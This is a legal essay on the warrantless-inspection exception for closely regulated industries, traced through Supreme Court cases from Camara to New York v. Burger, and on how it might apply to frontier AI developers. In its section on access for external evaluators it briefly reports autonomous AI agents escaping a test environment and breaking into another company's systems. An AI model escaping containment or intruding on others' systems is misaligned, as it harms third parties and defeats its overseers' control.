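# Warrantless Inspection of Closely Regulated Industries and Frontier AI Developers

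## Warrants, business premises and AI developers

In the United States, officials normally need a warrant, a written authorisation from a judge or magistrate, to search private property without the owner's consent. The rule covers offices, factories and warehouses as well as homes. Courts make an exception for closely regulated industries, where government supervision is so heavy that business owners can expect less privacy against inspection than other owners. A statute may allow inspectors to enter these businesses without a warrant. It is unsettled whether a statute could also allow warrantless inspections of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

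### The warrant rule

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people "in their persons, houses, papers, and effects, against unreasonable searches and seizures". It also allows a magistrate to issue a warrant only on "probable cause", and the warrant must describe the place to search and the things to seize. In a criminal investigation, probable cause means good reason to think that officers will find particular evidence in a particular place.

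The text of the Fourth Amendment does not require a warrant for every search, but judges have read it as generally requiring one. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967) restates the rule that, outside a few defined exceptions, a search of private property without consent is unreasonable unless a valid warrant authorises it. The rule is meant to ensure that someone other than the official who wants to search decides whether the search goes ahead. The same limits bind states and cities through the Fourteenth Amendment.

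For a long time it was unclear how much of this applied to administrative searches, which officials conduct to enforce a regulatory scheme rather than to gather evidence of a crime. In *Frank v. Maryland* (1959), five of the nine justices upheld a homeowner's conviction for refusing to admit a health inspector who had no warrant. They reasoned that such inspections touched only the edge of what the Constitution protects. The Court reversed its position eight years later, in two cases it decided on the same day.

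### Two refusals, in San Francisco and Seattle

Roland Camara leased the ground floor of a San Francisco apartment building. In November 1963, a housing inspector on a routine annual visit heard from the manager that Camara was living in the back of the ground floor, which the inspector said the building's permit did not allow. Camara refused to let the inspector in without a warrant. He refused again two days later, and again when two inspectors came later that month. The city had him arrested. The maximum penalty for refusing was a $500 fine and six months in jail.

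The U.S. Supreme Court held that San Francisco could not prosecute him for this. It granted that a housing inspection is less hostile than a police search, but found it odd that the Fourth Amendment should fully protect only people whom the police suspect of crimes. Housing codes also carry criminal penalties. A person facing an inspector at the door cannot tell whether the code calls for the inspection, how far the inspector may go, or whether the inspector is authorized to be there. A magistrate can check all of that without second-guessing the city's decision to inspect the neighbourhood.

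The city's supporters also argued that public health depended on these inspections. The Court considered this beside the point because the dispute was over whether inspectors needed a warrant, not whether they could inspect. The need for a warrant depended partly on whether "the burden of obtaining a warrant is likely to frustrate the governmental purpose" of the search. Nobody had claimed that housing inspections would fail if inspectors had to get warrants. Much of the later law on closely regulated industries developed because some regulators could make that claim.

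Camara also argued that a magistrate should issue a warrant only on evidence that his own rooms violated the code, but the Court disagreed. It reasoned that cities can secure general compliance only by inspecting all buildings periodically, because a hazard such as bad wiring cannot be seen from the street and the occupant may not know about it either. So a magistrate may issue an administrative warrant, a warrant for a regulatory inspection, whenever the building meets reasonable standards for choosing what to inspect. Those standards can be based on the time since the last inspection, the type of building or the condition of the area. By that reasoning, an agency with statutory power to inspect every large AI developer once a year could get a warrant for each of them without evidence of wrongdoing.

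In *See v. City of Seattle* (1967), the U.S. Supreme Court extended the warrant requirement for inspections to business premises. The Seattle fire department was inspecting buildings across the city, and See refused to open his locked warehouse. A court convicted him and gave him a suspended $100 fine. Washington's highest court upheld the conviction on the theory that businesses get less protection than homes. The Supreme Court reversed, reasoning that it had never excused an unreasonable criminal search because the search took place at a business, and that it had no reason to treat fire inspections differently.

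It is less obvious why a company should have this right, since the Amendment refers to people and houses. In *See*, the U.S. Supreme Court relied on an analogy with the subpoena, a formal order to hand over documents. When an agency subpoenas a corporation's books, the Fourth Amendment already requires that the demand be relevant, specific and limited in scope, and the company can ask a court to review it before facing any penalty. The Court reasoned that it would make no sense to limit demands for documents but not physical entry.

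*See* leaves regulators a good deal of room. The U.S. Supreme Court required warrants only for the parts of a business that are closed to the public, and it accepted that officials may reasonably inspect businesses in many more situations than homes. It also declined to question licensing schemes that require an inspection before a firm opens or sells a product. Under *Camara*, health officials can still act without a warrant in an emergency, for example to seize rotten food or impose a quarantine. But in *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978) the Court applied the warrant rule to federal workplace-safety inspectors, whose statute had let them enter almost any workplace without a warrant.

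The administrative warrant has had critics on both sides from the start. Justice Tom Clark, dissenting with two colleagues in both 1967 cases, thought it a sham that magistrates would rubber-stamp, but he also feared that it would hinder inspections. He pointed to Portland, Oregon, where home inspections were voluntary and occupants had refused 2,540 of 16,171 visits. The Institute for Justice (2025), a libertarian law firm, worries instead that the Court gave people less protection against a code inspector than against a police officer. Both complaints start from how easy the warrant is to get. That ease also weakens the case for inspecting without one, since an agency that can easily get a warrant will struggle to show that needing one would defeat the inspection's purpose.

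### No warrant, no notice, no suspicion

The subpoena procedure in *See* is an early form of what courts now call precompliance review, which gives an owner the chance to have a neutral decision-maker review an inspection demand before facing a penalty for refusing it. Justia's *Searches and Inspections in Noncriminal Cases* recounts that the Court required this in 2015 for hotel owners whose guest registers the police wanted to see. In practice, the agency makes its demand, the company objects, and a judge or an administrative hearing officer rules. The company can be fined or prosecuted only if it loses and still refuses.

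The obvious drawback is delay, since a company that objects on Monday and gets a ruling on Friday has had most of a week to tidy up. This is one reason debates about inspection so often confuse three separate properties. An inspection is *warrantless* if no judge or magistrate has approved it, *unannounced* if the owner has no advance notice, and *suspicionless* if officials have no particular reason to think the business has broken a rule.

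An inspection can be warrantless, unannounced or suspicionless without being all three. An inspector who gets an administrative warrant in the morning and arrives that afternoon is making an unannounced, suspicionless inspection with a warrant. An inspector who telephones a week ahead, has no warrant and threatens a fine for refusal is making a warrantless but announced inspection. An agency that acts on an employee's tip has suspicion, whether or not it has a warrant.

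Under *Camara*, inspectors should normally seek a warrant only after the occupant refuses entry, which gives the occupant some warning. In *See*, the U.S. Supreme Court left open whether inspectors could obtain warrants for business premises before being refused entry, "since surprise may often be a crucial aspect of routine inspections of business establishments". So even if AI inspections must come as a surprise, it does not follow that they must be warrantless.

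### What an inspector would examine

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest recent account of what an outsider would need to see. Its proposal concerns private auditors whom a company lets in, not government officials with legal powers, but both would examine much the same things. The paper groups these under models and systems, computing hardware, and governance. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists similar technical material, from model weights to the configuration of the company's infrastructure. Where each item is kept depends largely on who owns the computers.

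| Item | What an inspector could check | Likely location |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves | Whether the model under test is the one in use; how well the company guards it against theft | Servers that train and run the model, often a cloud provider's |
| Training and evaluation logs | Undeclared training runs; selective reporting of test results | The same servers, or the developer's internal systems |
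| Safeguards, such as filters on what goes into and comes out of a model | Whether they work as described; what the model does without them | Software running alongside the model |
| Internal deployments, meaning models that staff use whether or not the public can | Capabilities and permissions that the public product lacks | The developer's offices, with the computation in a data centre |
| Chips and records of their use | Whether declared computation matches logged computation; tampering | Data centres; records with both developer and provider |
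| Decision records and staff | Who approved a release, and whether practice follows policy | The developer's offices |

Internal deployments are the easiest item for an inspector to overlook. A developer has many models, including research versions and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product, so an inspector can correctly find the flagship product safe and still miss the developer's riskiest system. Spending data also suggests that much of a developer's activity lies outside its public products. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that serving customers accounted for less than a third of the company's $8.9 billion first-half bill for compute, the chips and data centres behind its models.

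How much access an inspector needs depends on the purpose of the inspection. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated three kinds of audit while varying how much of a model's inner workings the auditor could see. More queries and computing power helped more than deeper access when measuring whether a model treats two groups differently. Access to the internals was decisive for catching a developer who passes off a model's answer to one question as its answer to another. The models in that test were small classifiers, so the finding may not fully apply to frontier systems. Still, an inspector who may only query a model on the company's terms is poorly placed to detect cheating by the company.

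Brundage and colleagues reserve the most intrusive methods for the highest of their four levels of assurance, which aims to detect deliberate deception. At that level, auditors would make regular unannounced inspections, visit physical facilities at short notice and destroy sample chips to look for tampering. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought this level might become feasible in late 2027 if serious investment began soon.

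Hardware ownership complicates any inspection of "the developer's premises". OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* names Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers, and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI divisions belong to companies that own enormous numbers of chips, and xAI owned most of the hardware it used before SpaceX acquired it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that the cloud companies themselves also sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Some of the computing that runs a developer's model is therefore part of another firm's business.

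This is changing, at least for Anthropic. Anthropic (2025) announced custom-built data centres in Texas and New York with a partner, Fluidstack. The Information's *Anthropic in Talks to Cement Control Over More Data Centers* describes early talks to lease up to a gigawatt of capacity as a direct tenant, and Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that the company plans to set up its own data centres. For now, an inspector with authority over only a developer's offices would find the staff and many of the records, but few of the chips. The inspector might be able to reach the weights from a terminal, but would have to rely on the company's account of what was running elsewhere. To enter the data centre, the inspector would have to enter the premises of a cloud company, which has its own Fourth Amendment rights.

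Today outsiders see these things only if the developer agrees. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) find that external evaluators often get limited access to models, limited information and little time. Access was limited even after a serious incident in which autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The only outside investigation consisted of three researchers working for six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had seven pre-agreed questions to answer and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. Developers have reason to be cautious, since deep access can expose trade secrets and users' private data, but these terms let the company decide what outsiders see.

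A statute could take that decision away from the company. If it required *Camara*-style warrants, a magistrate would make part of the decision, by asking whether the agency had reasonable standards for choosing this developer and this data centre. A statute could also go further and allow inspections without a warrant. Legislatures have done that for closely regulated industries, subject to a three-part test from *New York v. Burger* (1987), but in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) the U.S. Supreme Court refused to let a city do it for hotels.

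## How the exception began with liquor, guns and mines

The exception for closely regulated industries grew out of four Supreme Court cases between 1970 and 1981, involving a caterer, a pawnbroker, a plumbing and electrical firm and a quarry. In each case someone asked an inspector for a warrant, and the inspector had none. The Court sometimes excused this. Its main reason in 1970 was the long history of government liquor inspection, but by 1981 it was how Congress had written the inspection statute. That change matters a good deal for an industry too young to have a history of inspection.

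### A locked storeroom

*Colonnade Catering Corp. v. United States*, decided by the U.S. Supreme Court in 1970, concerned a caterer with a New York licence to serve alcohol. A federal tax agent who was a guest at a party on the premises noticed a possible breach of the liquor tax laws. Agents returned during another party, inspected the cellar without the manager's consent and asked to see inside a locked liquor storeroom, which only the company's president could open. When he arrived, he asked whether they had a warrant. They said they did not need one, but he still refused to open the storeroom, and an agent broke the lock. The agents took bottles they apparently suspected the caterer of refilling illegally, and the caterer sued to get them back and keep them out of evidence.

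Congress had authorized Treasury officials to enter a liquor dealer's premises during business hours and inspect the records and stock. It had set a $500 penalty for refusing them entry but had not mentioned breaking locks.

The government relied heavily on history. An English law of 1660 let commissioners enter brewing houses on demand, and Massachusetts had a similar law in 1692. In 1791, the year the states ratified the Fourth Amendment, Congress taxed spirits and let officers inspect distilleries and importers' premises without a warrant. Presumably the people who banned unreasonable searches did not consider these inspections unreasonable. The Court agreed that Congress had "broad power to design such powers of inspection" for liquor, and that the warrant rule from *See* did not apply.

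The caterer still won, because Congress had made refusing entry punishable by a fine, and the Court held that this choice ruled out forced entry without a warrant. Chief Justice Warren Burger, dissenting with two colleagues, thought Congress could hardly have been so naive. The $500 fine was the price of four or five cases of spirits in 1970, so a dealer with a large illegal stock would do better to pay it and refuse entry.

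The caterer would also have won under *See*, so the Court did not need the exception to decide the case. Kress and Iannelli (1986), in *Administrative Search and Seizure Whither the Warrant*, nonetheless infer that the Court would have accepted forced entry if Congress had authorised it. The Court also attached a condition, which became more important later, that the ordinary Fourth Amendment restrictions apply where Congress authorises inspections but makes no rules for conducting them.

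### The pawnbroker's rifles

The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Biswell* (1972) involved a search without forced entry. A Treasury agent and a city policeman visited a pawnbroker who held a federal licence to sell sporting weapons. The agent looked through the books and asked to enter a locked gun storeroom. When the pawnbroker asked about a warrant, the agent handed him a copy of a section of the Gun Control Act of 1968 that let officials enter a dealer's premises during business hours to inspect records and guns. "Well, that's what it says so I guess it's okay," the pawnbroker said, and unlocked the door. The agent found two sawed-off rifles that the licence did not cover.

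A court convicted the pawnbroker of dealing in such weapons without having paid a special tax. An appeals court overturned the conviction, holding that the inspection power was unconstitutional and that the pawnbroker's consent was invalid. (Tom Clark, who had dissented in *Camara* and *See*, wrote that opinion after retiring from the Supreme Court.)

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed, without claiming that the pawnbroker had freely agreed to the search. It compared him to a householder who steps aside for an officer with a warrant. The householder may prefer no search, but the officer has lawful authority either way. If a scheme carefully limits the time, place and scope of inspections, the legality of a search depends "not on consent but on the authority of a valid statute".

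The Court upheld this statute partly because gun inspections depended on surprise. In *See*, inspectors were looking for breaches of the building code, which are hard to hide or to fix quickly, so they lost little by getting a warrant first. Guns are easier to move, and the Court concluded that "unannounced, even frequent, inspections are essential" to deter dealers from breaking the law. It added that a warrant loose enough to give inspectors the flexibility they needed would hardly protect the dealer anyway. That last argument could justify much more than warrantless gun inspections, since Clark had said much the same of administrative warrants in general.

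The other reason was that anyone who chooses to sell guns under a federal licence knows that officials will inspect the guns and the records. The government also sent every licensee a compilation of the rules each year, including the limits of the inspector's authority, so the dealer "is not left to wonder about the purposes of the inspector".

The Court admitted that federal gun regulation was not as deeply rooted as liquor regulation, and it relied much less on history and more on the importance of controlling the gun trade to prevent violent crime. Justice William Douglas, who had written the liquor opinion, dissented. He pointed out that the two inspection statutes were almost identical and that neither authorised forced entry. In his view, a search over the owner's objection is forcible even without violence, and reading the owner the law until he gives in does not make it voluntary.

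### Every workplace in the country

If the age of the regulation mattered so little, the exception could spread. The Labor Department tried to extend it to almost every employer in the United States, but the Supreme Court rejected the attempt in *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978).

On September 11, 1975, a federal safety inspector entered the customer area of Barlow's, a plumbing and electrical business in Pocatello, Idaho, and asked to see where the employees worked. Bill Barlow, who ran the company, asked whether anyone had complained. Nobody had; the firm had come up in the agency's selection process. Barlow asked for a warrant and refused entry when the inspector could not produce one. He refused again the following January, when the inspector returned with a court order, and sued to stop such inspections. The Supreme Court ruled for him, 5 to 3.

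The Occupational Safety and Health Act let inspectors enter any place where an employee worked, at reasonable times and within reasonable limits. The government argued that businesses in interstate commerce had long been used to close supervision of working conditions, citing a 1936 law that set minimum wages and maximum hours for government contractors. The Court did not think that law had prepared businesses across the economy for detailed safety regulation. Liquor and guns were exceptions because they had "a long tradition of close government supervision", and anyone entering those trades must already know about it. The government's argument would have extended the exception to businesses generally.

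(It is a little odd to find guns in that sentence, given that the Court had said six years earlier that gun regulation did not have liquor's roots.)

The government also argued that it needed surprise. The Court answered that a judge can issue a warrant *ex parte*, without hearing from the owner, so an inspector who is refused entry can return unannounced with a warrant. It expected most owners to let inspectors in without one. It also noted that the Labor Department's own regulations already required inspectors to stop and report to their superiors when an owner refused, which suggested that the department could tolerate the delay. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the dissenters, thought that more owners would refuse once they had a right to, and that inspectors would end up getting warrants before every visit. Both sides were guessing, and the majority admitted in a footnote that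 it would have to wait for the evidence.

The majority was more convincing on what a warrant adds. Without one, inspectors had "almost unbridled discretion" over when to search and whom. The Labor Department told the Court that it chose firms using accident experience and the number of workers exposed to danger. But its application for the order against Barlow's neither described such a programme nor gave facts to show why the firm fell within it. The department may well have had a sensible plan, but nobody outside it had checked that the inspector was following it.

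One footnote is directly relevant to businesses, such as AI developers, whose important property is largely files. The department claimed that inspectors could also examine, without a warrant, any records "directly related to the purpose of the inspection". The Court rejected this claim and said that defining the scope of a search is particularly important where documents are involved.

The Court said it was ruling on this statute alone. Another statute might allow inspections without warrants, depending on its "specific enforcement needs and privacy guarantees", and laws covering a single industry might well qualify. Environmental Law Reporter's *Supreme Court Invalidates Warrantless Entry Under OSHA* (1978) still warned of substantial repercussions for the enforcement of environmental laws, and Stevens listed mine, meat and food inspection among the powers now in doubt. Eight years later,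 Kress and Iannelli reviewed the cases, surveyed federal agencies and found that none of the feared drastic effects had occurred.

### Mines and quarries

One of the statutes on Stevens's list concerned mines, and its 1977 successor reached the U.S. Supreme Court in *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981). In July 1978 a federal inspector went to the quarries of the Waukesha Lime and Stone Company to see whether it had corrected 25 violations found in an earlier inspection. After about an hour the company's president, Douglas Dewey, told the inspector to get a warrant. The inspector issued a citation instead, and the Secretary of Labor sued to stop the company from refusing again. The trial judge ruled for the company. Eight justices voted to reverse, seven of them in an opinion by Justice Thurgood Marshall.

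Marshall's opinion first addresses whether Congress could reasonably think that warrantless inspections were necessary. Mining was among the most dangerous industries in the country, and a Senate report had described how easily mine operators could conceal hazards if they had warning. The Court readily deferred to Congress on this point, more than it had for ordinary workplaces three years earlier.

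The "only real issue" left, the Court said, was whether the inspection programme was certain and regular enough to substitute for a warrant. The Court found that it was, and its reasons amount to a fairly detailed description of the statute.

The Mine Safety and Health Act required inspections of every mine, at least twice a year for surface mines and four times a year for underground ones. If a mine gave off explosive gas, inspectors had to come at irregular intervals of 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the mine. They also had to return to check on earlier violations, and to come at once if a miner reported a violation or an imminent danger. These requirements left officials much less choice about whom to inspect. Inspections could still surprise mine operators, because the Act forbade advance notice.

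The Act and published federal regulations also set out the safety standards that operators had to meet, and the Secretary had to tell operators about proposed new ones. So an operator could know in advance what an inspector would look for. The workplace safety law had published standards too, but it had no rule about which of the country's millions of workplaces an inspector should visit, or how often.

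Finally, inspectors could not force their way in. If an operator refused entry, the Secretary had to ask a federal court for an injunction forbidding further refusals. In court, the operator could argue that the inspection exceeded the government's authority, or ask the judge to protect some unusual privacy interest. The opinion cites a case in which a court had ordered inspectors to keep a mine's trade secrets confidential.

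A lawsuit is a strange feature to find in a defence of warrantless inspection, because it gives the operator more warning than an *ex parte* warrant does, as Justice Potter Stewart's dissent makes fairly plain. The Act still put pressure on operators, since refusal could be expensive even before the lawsuit ended. An administrative law judge upheld a $1,000 penalty against Dewey's company, which could appeal but had not been able to challenge the inspector's demand before receiving the citation. The mine procedure therefore gave operators less than full precompliance review, but much more than a choice between admitting the inspector and paying a penalty.

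Stewart was not persuaded that any of this distinguished mines from ordinary workplaces. The mine and workplace safety laws had similar aims and nearly parallel wording, and "mines" ranged from deep coal pits to sand and gravel operations, with very different injury rates. Congress had made no explicit finding that stone quarries were dangerous. The majority replied in a footnote that including them in the Act was presumptively as good as a finding. I think most readers would agree that Stewart had the stronger argument on that point, but it does not address the Act's fixed schedule of inspections, which the workplace law did not have.

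### The nuclear power remark

Dewey's company also made the argument that had convinced the trial judge. The Court had said in Barlow's case that the exception was for trades with a long tradition of close supervision. Stone quarries had come under federal safety law only in 1966, so the company argued that the exception did not cover them.

The U.S. Supreme Court replied that the exception ultimately depends on how pervasive and regular the regulation is. How long an industry has been regulated will often be an important factor, but it cannot be the only one. Otherwise a new industry such as nuclear power, with its "enormous potential safety and health problems", could never be open to warrantless inspection "simply because of the recent vintage of regulation", a result the Court called absurd.

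Advocates of surprise inspections of AI developers would naturally cite this passage. The Court's rejection of the company's argument about history is binding law, because the Court had to reject that argument to rule against the quarry. The remark about nuclear power is only an illustration, since no nuclear plant was before the Court.

In its nuclear power example, the Court objected to a rule that would forbid warrantless inspections of a new industry "even under the most carefully structured inspection program", so it was assuming that Congress had already built the programme. Congress had also passed the Atomic Energy Act in 1954, and by 1981 nuclear operators worked under federal licences and detailed safety rules. The passage therefore helps a young industry's regulator answer the objection that the industry has not been regulated for long enough, but it does not suggest that danger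 can make up for a lack of regulation.

A federal court in New Jersey applied the decision to nuclear material that same year, in a case that Kress and Iannelli describe. Radiation Technology was a federally licensed commercial irradiator, not a power company. Inspectors had made five visits without warrants and found, among other things, that the company was letting unauthorised people use radioactive material. The court upheld the inspections, reasoning that the violations were brief and easy to conceal, so the delay of getting a warrant could have defeated the purpose. It also found that the licence, the Atomic Energy Act and the many regulations under it were an adequate substitute for a warrant. It acknowledged that these inspectors had somewhat more discretion than mine inspectors, since they could come at all reasonable times. The ruling is some evidence that a statute can depart from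 the mine model and still be upheld, though it comes from a single trial court.

### Whether anyone consented

These cases share the idea that a person who enters a regulated trade has agreed to inspection. The Court put it most plainly in *Almeida-Sanchez v. United States* (1973), a case about Border Patrol searches of cars. To distinguish motorists from liquor and gun dealers, it said the businessman in a regulated industry "in effect consents" to the restrictions that come with it. The majority in Barlow's case repeated the phrase.

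This argument has some merit. A person deciding in 1972 whether to open a gun shop could read the statute, weigh the inspections against the profits, and choose another business. Some licensing schemes also get actual consent. Kress and Iannelli mention racehorse trainers in Pennsylvania who signed a consent to searches when they applied for their licences.

But implied consent is a peculiar kind of consent, because the gun dealer would have committed a crime by refusing an inspection. The Court upheld that inspection based on the statute, not on his consent. And if knowing about an inspection power counts as agreeing to it, Congress can create consent by publishing the power. By that logic, Barlow had consented too. The majority in his case called this sort of consent fictional when the government tried to infer it from doing business across state lines. Stevens responded that "consent is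 fictional in both contexts", for gun dealers as well as plumbers, and that the real question was whether Congress had judged the inspections necessary.

Stewart believed in the consent theory and thought the quarry decision was incompatible with it, because many quarry owners were in business before 1966 and could not have accepted, on entering the trade, restrictions that did not yet exist. The same would be true of existing AI developers if Congress passed an inspection law now. Stewart concluded that Congress could now remove an industry's protection against warrantless searches by labeling it dangerous and regulating it heavily, and so do industry by industry what the Court had forbidden it to do for all industries at once.

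The quarry decision reduces consent to notice. The regulation has to be so comprehensive and well defined that an owner "cannot help but be aware" of periodic inspections for specific purposes. Stewart called this limit meaningless because owners would learn of the inspections only when Congress told them. That seems too harsh. Notice does not justify an inspection, but it lets an owner tell a proper inspection from an improper one, which is part of what a warrant is for.

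Justice William Rehnquist made a different objection. He argued that Congress had regulated drug crime pervasively, and for longer than it had regulated mining, yet the Court would never let it authorise warrantless searches of suspected drug houses. Heavy regulation therefore could not justify such searches by itself. He still voted for the government, because the quarry was largely visible from outside the property. His example is a good argument against a rule that more law always means less privacy, but a weaker one against a rule that also requires limits on the inspector.

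### Drafting becomes the test

Lower courts soon enforced the limits. In Illinois, officers were using a state law to search used car parts businesses, sometimes for hours, and marking the stock with indelible ink. One officer relied on a version of the consent theory, saying, "I licensed you. I can go anywhere I want." As Kress and Iannelli recount, a federal judge accepted that thieves can strip a stolen car quickly and that the state had a real need for warrantless inspections, but still struck down the power to search premises, because a right to inspect at "any reasonable time" left the officers nearly as free as the workplace inspectors in Barlow's case. Illinois could have fixed this by writing a tighter statute.

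In a dispute between Dow Chemical and the Environmental Protection Agency, a Michigan judge similarly held in 1982 that the Clean Air Act's inspection power could not replace a warrant, because it covered a great many industries and gave no standards for choosing among them. An appeals court overturned the ruling without deciding that question. It found that the agency had not conducted a search when it photographed Dow's plant from the air.

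The Court left unclear how much of the mine statute other legislatures had to copy. Kress and Iannelli quote one commentator who praised Marshall's opinion as a workable synthesis and another who complained that it did not identify the features a statute must have. The complaint is fair, because the Court emphasized the mine inspectors' timetable but also cited the liquor and gun cases with approval, and neither statute in those cases specified how often inspectors should come.

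## The three-part test of New York v. Burger

By 1981 the U.S. Supreme Court had decided that a statute could substitute for a warrant, but it had not given lower courts a test to apply to other industries. *New York v. Burger* (1987), a case about stolen cars, supplied that test. It set three conditions for inspecting a closely regulated business without a warrant and applied them rather leniently.

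### A junkyard in Brooklyn

Joseph Burger ran a junkyard in Brooklyn, an open lot behind a high metal fence, where he dismantled cars and sold the parts. At about noon on November 17, 1982, five plainclothes officers from the Auto Crimes Division of the New York City police came to inspect it. The division visited between five and ten such businesses a day. The officers asked for Burger's licence and his "police book", a record of the vehicles and parts he had acquired, and he told them he had neither.

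The officers said they would inspect the yard, and Burger did not object. They copied identification numbers from several vehicles and parts, checked them against a police computer and found that some were stolen. They also found a wheelchair and a walker that had been in a stolen vehicle. They arrested Burger, who faced five counts of possessing stolen property and one of running an unregistered dismantling business.

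The officers had no warrant. They relied on a New York law that required vehicle dismantlers to register and keep a police book. During business hours, dismantlers had to show the book to any police officer or motor vehicles official who asked, and let them examine any vehicles or parts on the premises that had to be recorded in it. Refusing was a misdemeanour. New York passed the law in 1973 and added the inspection power in 1979.

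The trial court refused Burger's request to exclude the evidence, and an intermediate appeals court upheld that decision, but New York's highest court ruled for him in 1986. It held that the law allowed searches "undertaken solely to uncover evidence of criminality", with regulation as a pretence. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed by 6 votes to 3, in an opinion by Justice Harry Blackmun. Justice William Brennan dissented, joined by Thurgood Marshall and, on most points, Sandra Day O'Connor. Marshall joined the dissent even though he had written the quarry opinion from which Blackmun took much of the test.

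### Is a junkyard closely regulated?

Blackmun first considers whether the industry is closely regulated. If it is not, the ordinary warrant rule applies instead of the three conditions. Owners in a closely regulated industry have a weaker claim to privacy, but a warrantless inspection is still unlawful unless it meets all three conditions.

The Court readily found that vehicle dismantling was closely regulated. Dismantlers had to register, pay a fee, keep the police book, and display their registration number at the yard and on the parts that passed through it. Those who disobeyed risked fines, criminal penalties and the loss of their licence. The opinion also lists inspection statutes for similar businesses in 38 other states.

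The law and the trade were both new, but the Court called the car junkyard "simply a new branch of an industry" that New York had regulated for generations. Junk shops in the city had faced record-keeping rules and warrantless inspections for at least 140 years. An older business's regulatory history can therefore count toward that of a new one. The Court also repeated its remark about nuclear power in a footnote, but it did not have to rely on it because it had linked junkyards to an older regulated trade.

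Brennan thought that vehicle dismantlers were regulated far too lightly to count as a closely regulated industry. No rule governed the condition of their premises, their equipment, their hours or their method of working. New York City imposed similar or stricter requirements on bowling alleys, laundries, locksmiths and coffeehouses, so if junkyards were closely regulated, nearly every business in the city was too. He thought the old rules for junk shops did not show close regulation either, because they had been about as light as the new ones. He also refused to count the inspections themselves as evidence of close regulation, calling that "obvious bootstrapping".

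The majority answered a similar argument from the American Civil Liberties Union by saying that the volume of regulation was relevant but not decisive. The deciding question was whether the rules make owners aware that inspections will come, which is the notice standard from the quarry case. This is an odd way to settle the threshold question, because the Court uses the same standard again as part of its third condition. A legislature that clearly announces inspections thereby helps to show both that the industry is closely regulated and that the inspections are fair.

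Brennan's argument seems stronger, and the Court moved towards his view in 2015 when it refused in *Patel* to treat hotels as closely regulated. The disagreement matters for any new industry. Under the majority's reasoning, a law requiring AI developers to register, keep records of their training runs and show those records to inspectors might have come close to meeting the threshold. Brennan would have wanted rules about how developers train, secure and release their models.

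### The three conditions

Once an industry passes the threshold, a warrantless inspection is reasonable only if it meets these conditions:

1. There must be a "substantial" government interest behind the regulatory scheme under which officials make the inspection.
2. Warrantless inspections must be "necessary to further [the] regulatory scheme".
3. The inspection programme must provide a "constitutionally adequate substitute for a warrant", in terms of "the certainty and regularity of its application".

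The third condition requires a statute to serve the two functions of a warrant. It must give owners notice that the search is lawful and has a properly defined scope. It must also limit inspectors' discretion, which the Court said requires careful limits on the search's time, place and scope.

New York easily met the first condition, a substantial government interest. Owners had reported more than 130,000 cars stolen in the state in 1976, losses worth over $225 million, and junkyards were a major market for stolen vehicles and parts. Brennan wanted to require an "urgent" interest instead of a substantial one. As the test stands, it is hard to think of a serious safety law that would fail this condition.

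The second condition has two parts. Regulating dismantlers had to help reduce car theft, and warrantless inspections had to help enforce the regulations. The Court accepted the first because thieves need buyers. It accepted the second because stolen cars and parts move through a yard quickly, so inspectors had to come often and without notice to have much chance of finding them.

"Necessary" is a weaker word here than it sounds. Brennan repeated what the Court had told the Labor Department in Barlow's case, that inspectors who need surprise can get a warrant *ex parte*. Blackmun's opinion does not explain why that option sufficed for a plumbing firm but not for a junkyard.

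The Burger opinion quotes United States v. Biswell, a case about a gun dealer, for the point that a warrant flexible enough for these inspections would give the dealer little protection. This argument depends on frequent inspections. Inspectors who repeatedly return to the same junkyards would need many warrants based on much the same facts, and a magistrate would have little to check. An agency that plans one or two surprise visits a year has a much weaker argument.

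### Certainty and regularity

The words "certainty and regularity" come from the quarry case, where the Court warned against inspections so "random, infrequent, or unpredictable" that an owner has no real expectation of them. An inspection programme is certain if owners can count on inspections happening under the statute, and regular if the visits follow some pattern set by law rather than an inspector's whim. Inspections can still be unannounced, as the mine inspections were.

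The New York law supplied very little of this, as a comparison with the mine statute makes clear.

| | Federal mine statute | New York junkyard statute |
|---|---|---|
| Number of inspections | At least two a year for surface mines and four for underground mines | No minimum or maximum |
| Choice of business | Every mine | No rule |
| What inspectors check | Compliance with detailed safety standards | The police book, and the vehicles and parts that belong in it |
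| Who inspects | Federal mine inspectors | Any police officer or motor vehicles official |
| If the owner refuses | The government can impose a penalty, but must ask a court to order entry | The owner commits a misdemeanour |

The U.S. Supreme Court still found the New York law adequate, saying it informed dismantlers that inspections would be regular. Brennan replied that the law did not guarantee any inspections at all. The text supports him, because it required a dismantler to produce the book "upon request" but did not require any official to request it. The police apparently picked yards from a list that detectives had compiled, and the state could not explain why they had picked Burger's that day. Brennan saw the same defect in the New York law as in the workplace safety law.

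The majority relied on the limits that the law did contain. Officers could inspect only dismantlers and related businesses, only during business hours, and could examine only the records and the stock those records were supposed to cover. Burger objected that the law did not limit how often officers could come. The Court replied that a cap on visits was one factor among others and that the gun statute had no cap either. Brennan thought these limits were weak and wrote that, apart from the restriction to business hours, it was "open season".

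Two laws of very different strictness have therefore met the third condition. A legislature would be fairly safe copying the mine statute. Copying the junkyard statute would be riskier, because it would rely on the most lenient application of that condition, and the justice who wrote the quarry opinion did not join the majority in the junkyard case.

### Inspectors who were police officers

Brennan's last objection was that the officers had not been enforcing a regulation. Burger told them at the start that he had no licence and no police book, and by then he had broken every rule in the scheme. Possessing stolen parts violated the criminal law, not the scheme. Brennan argued that anything the officers looked for next could only be evidence of crime, so they needed a warrant based on probable cause. The wheelchair and the walker supported his point, since neither is a vehicle or part of one.

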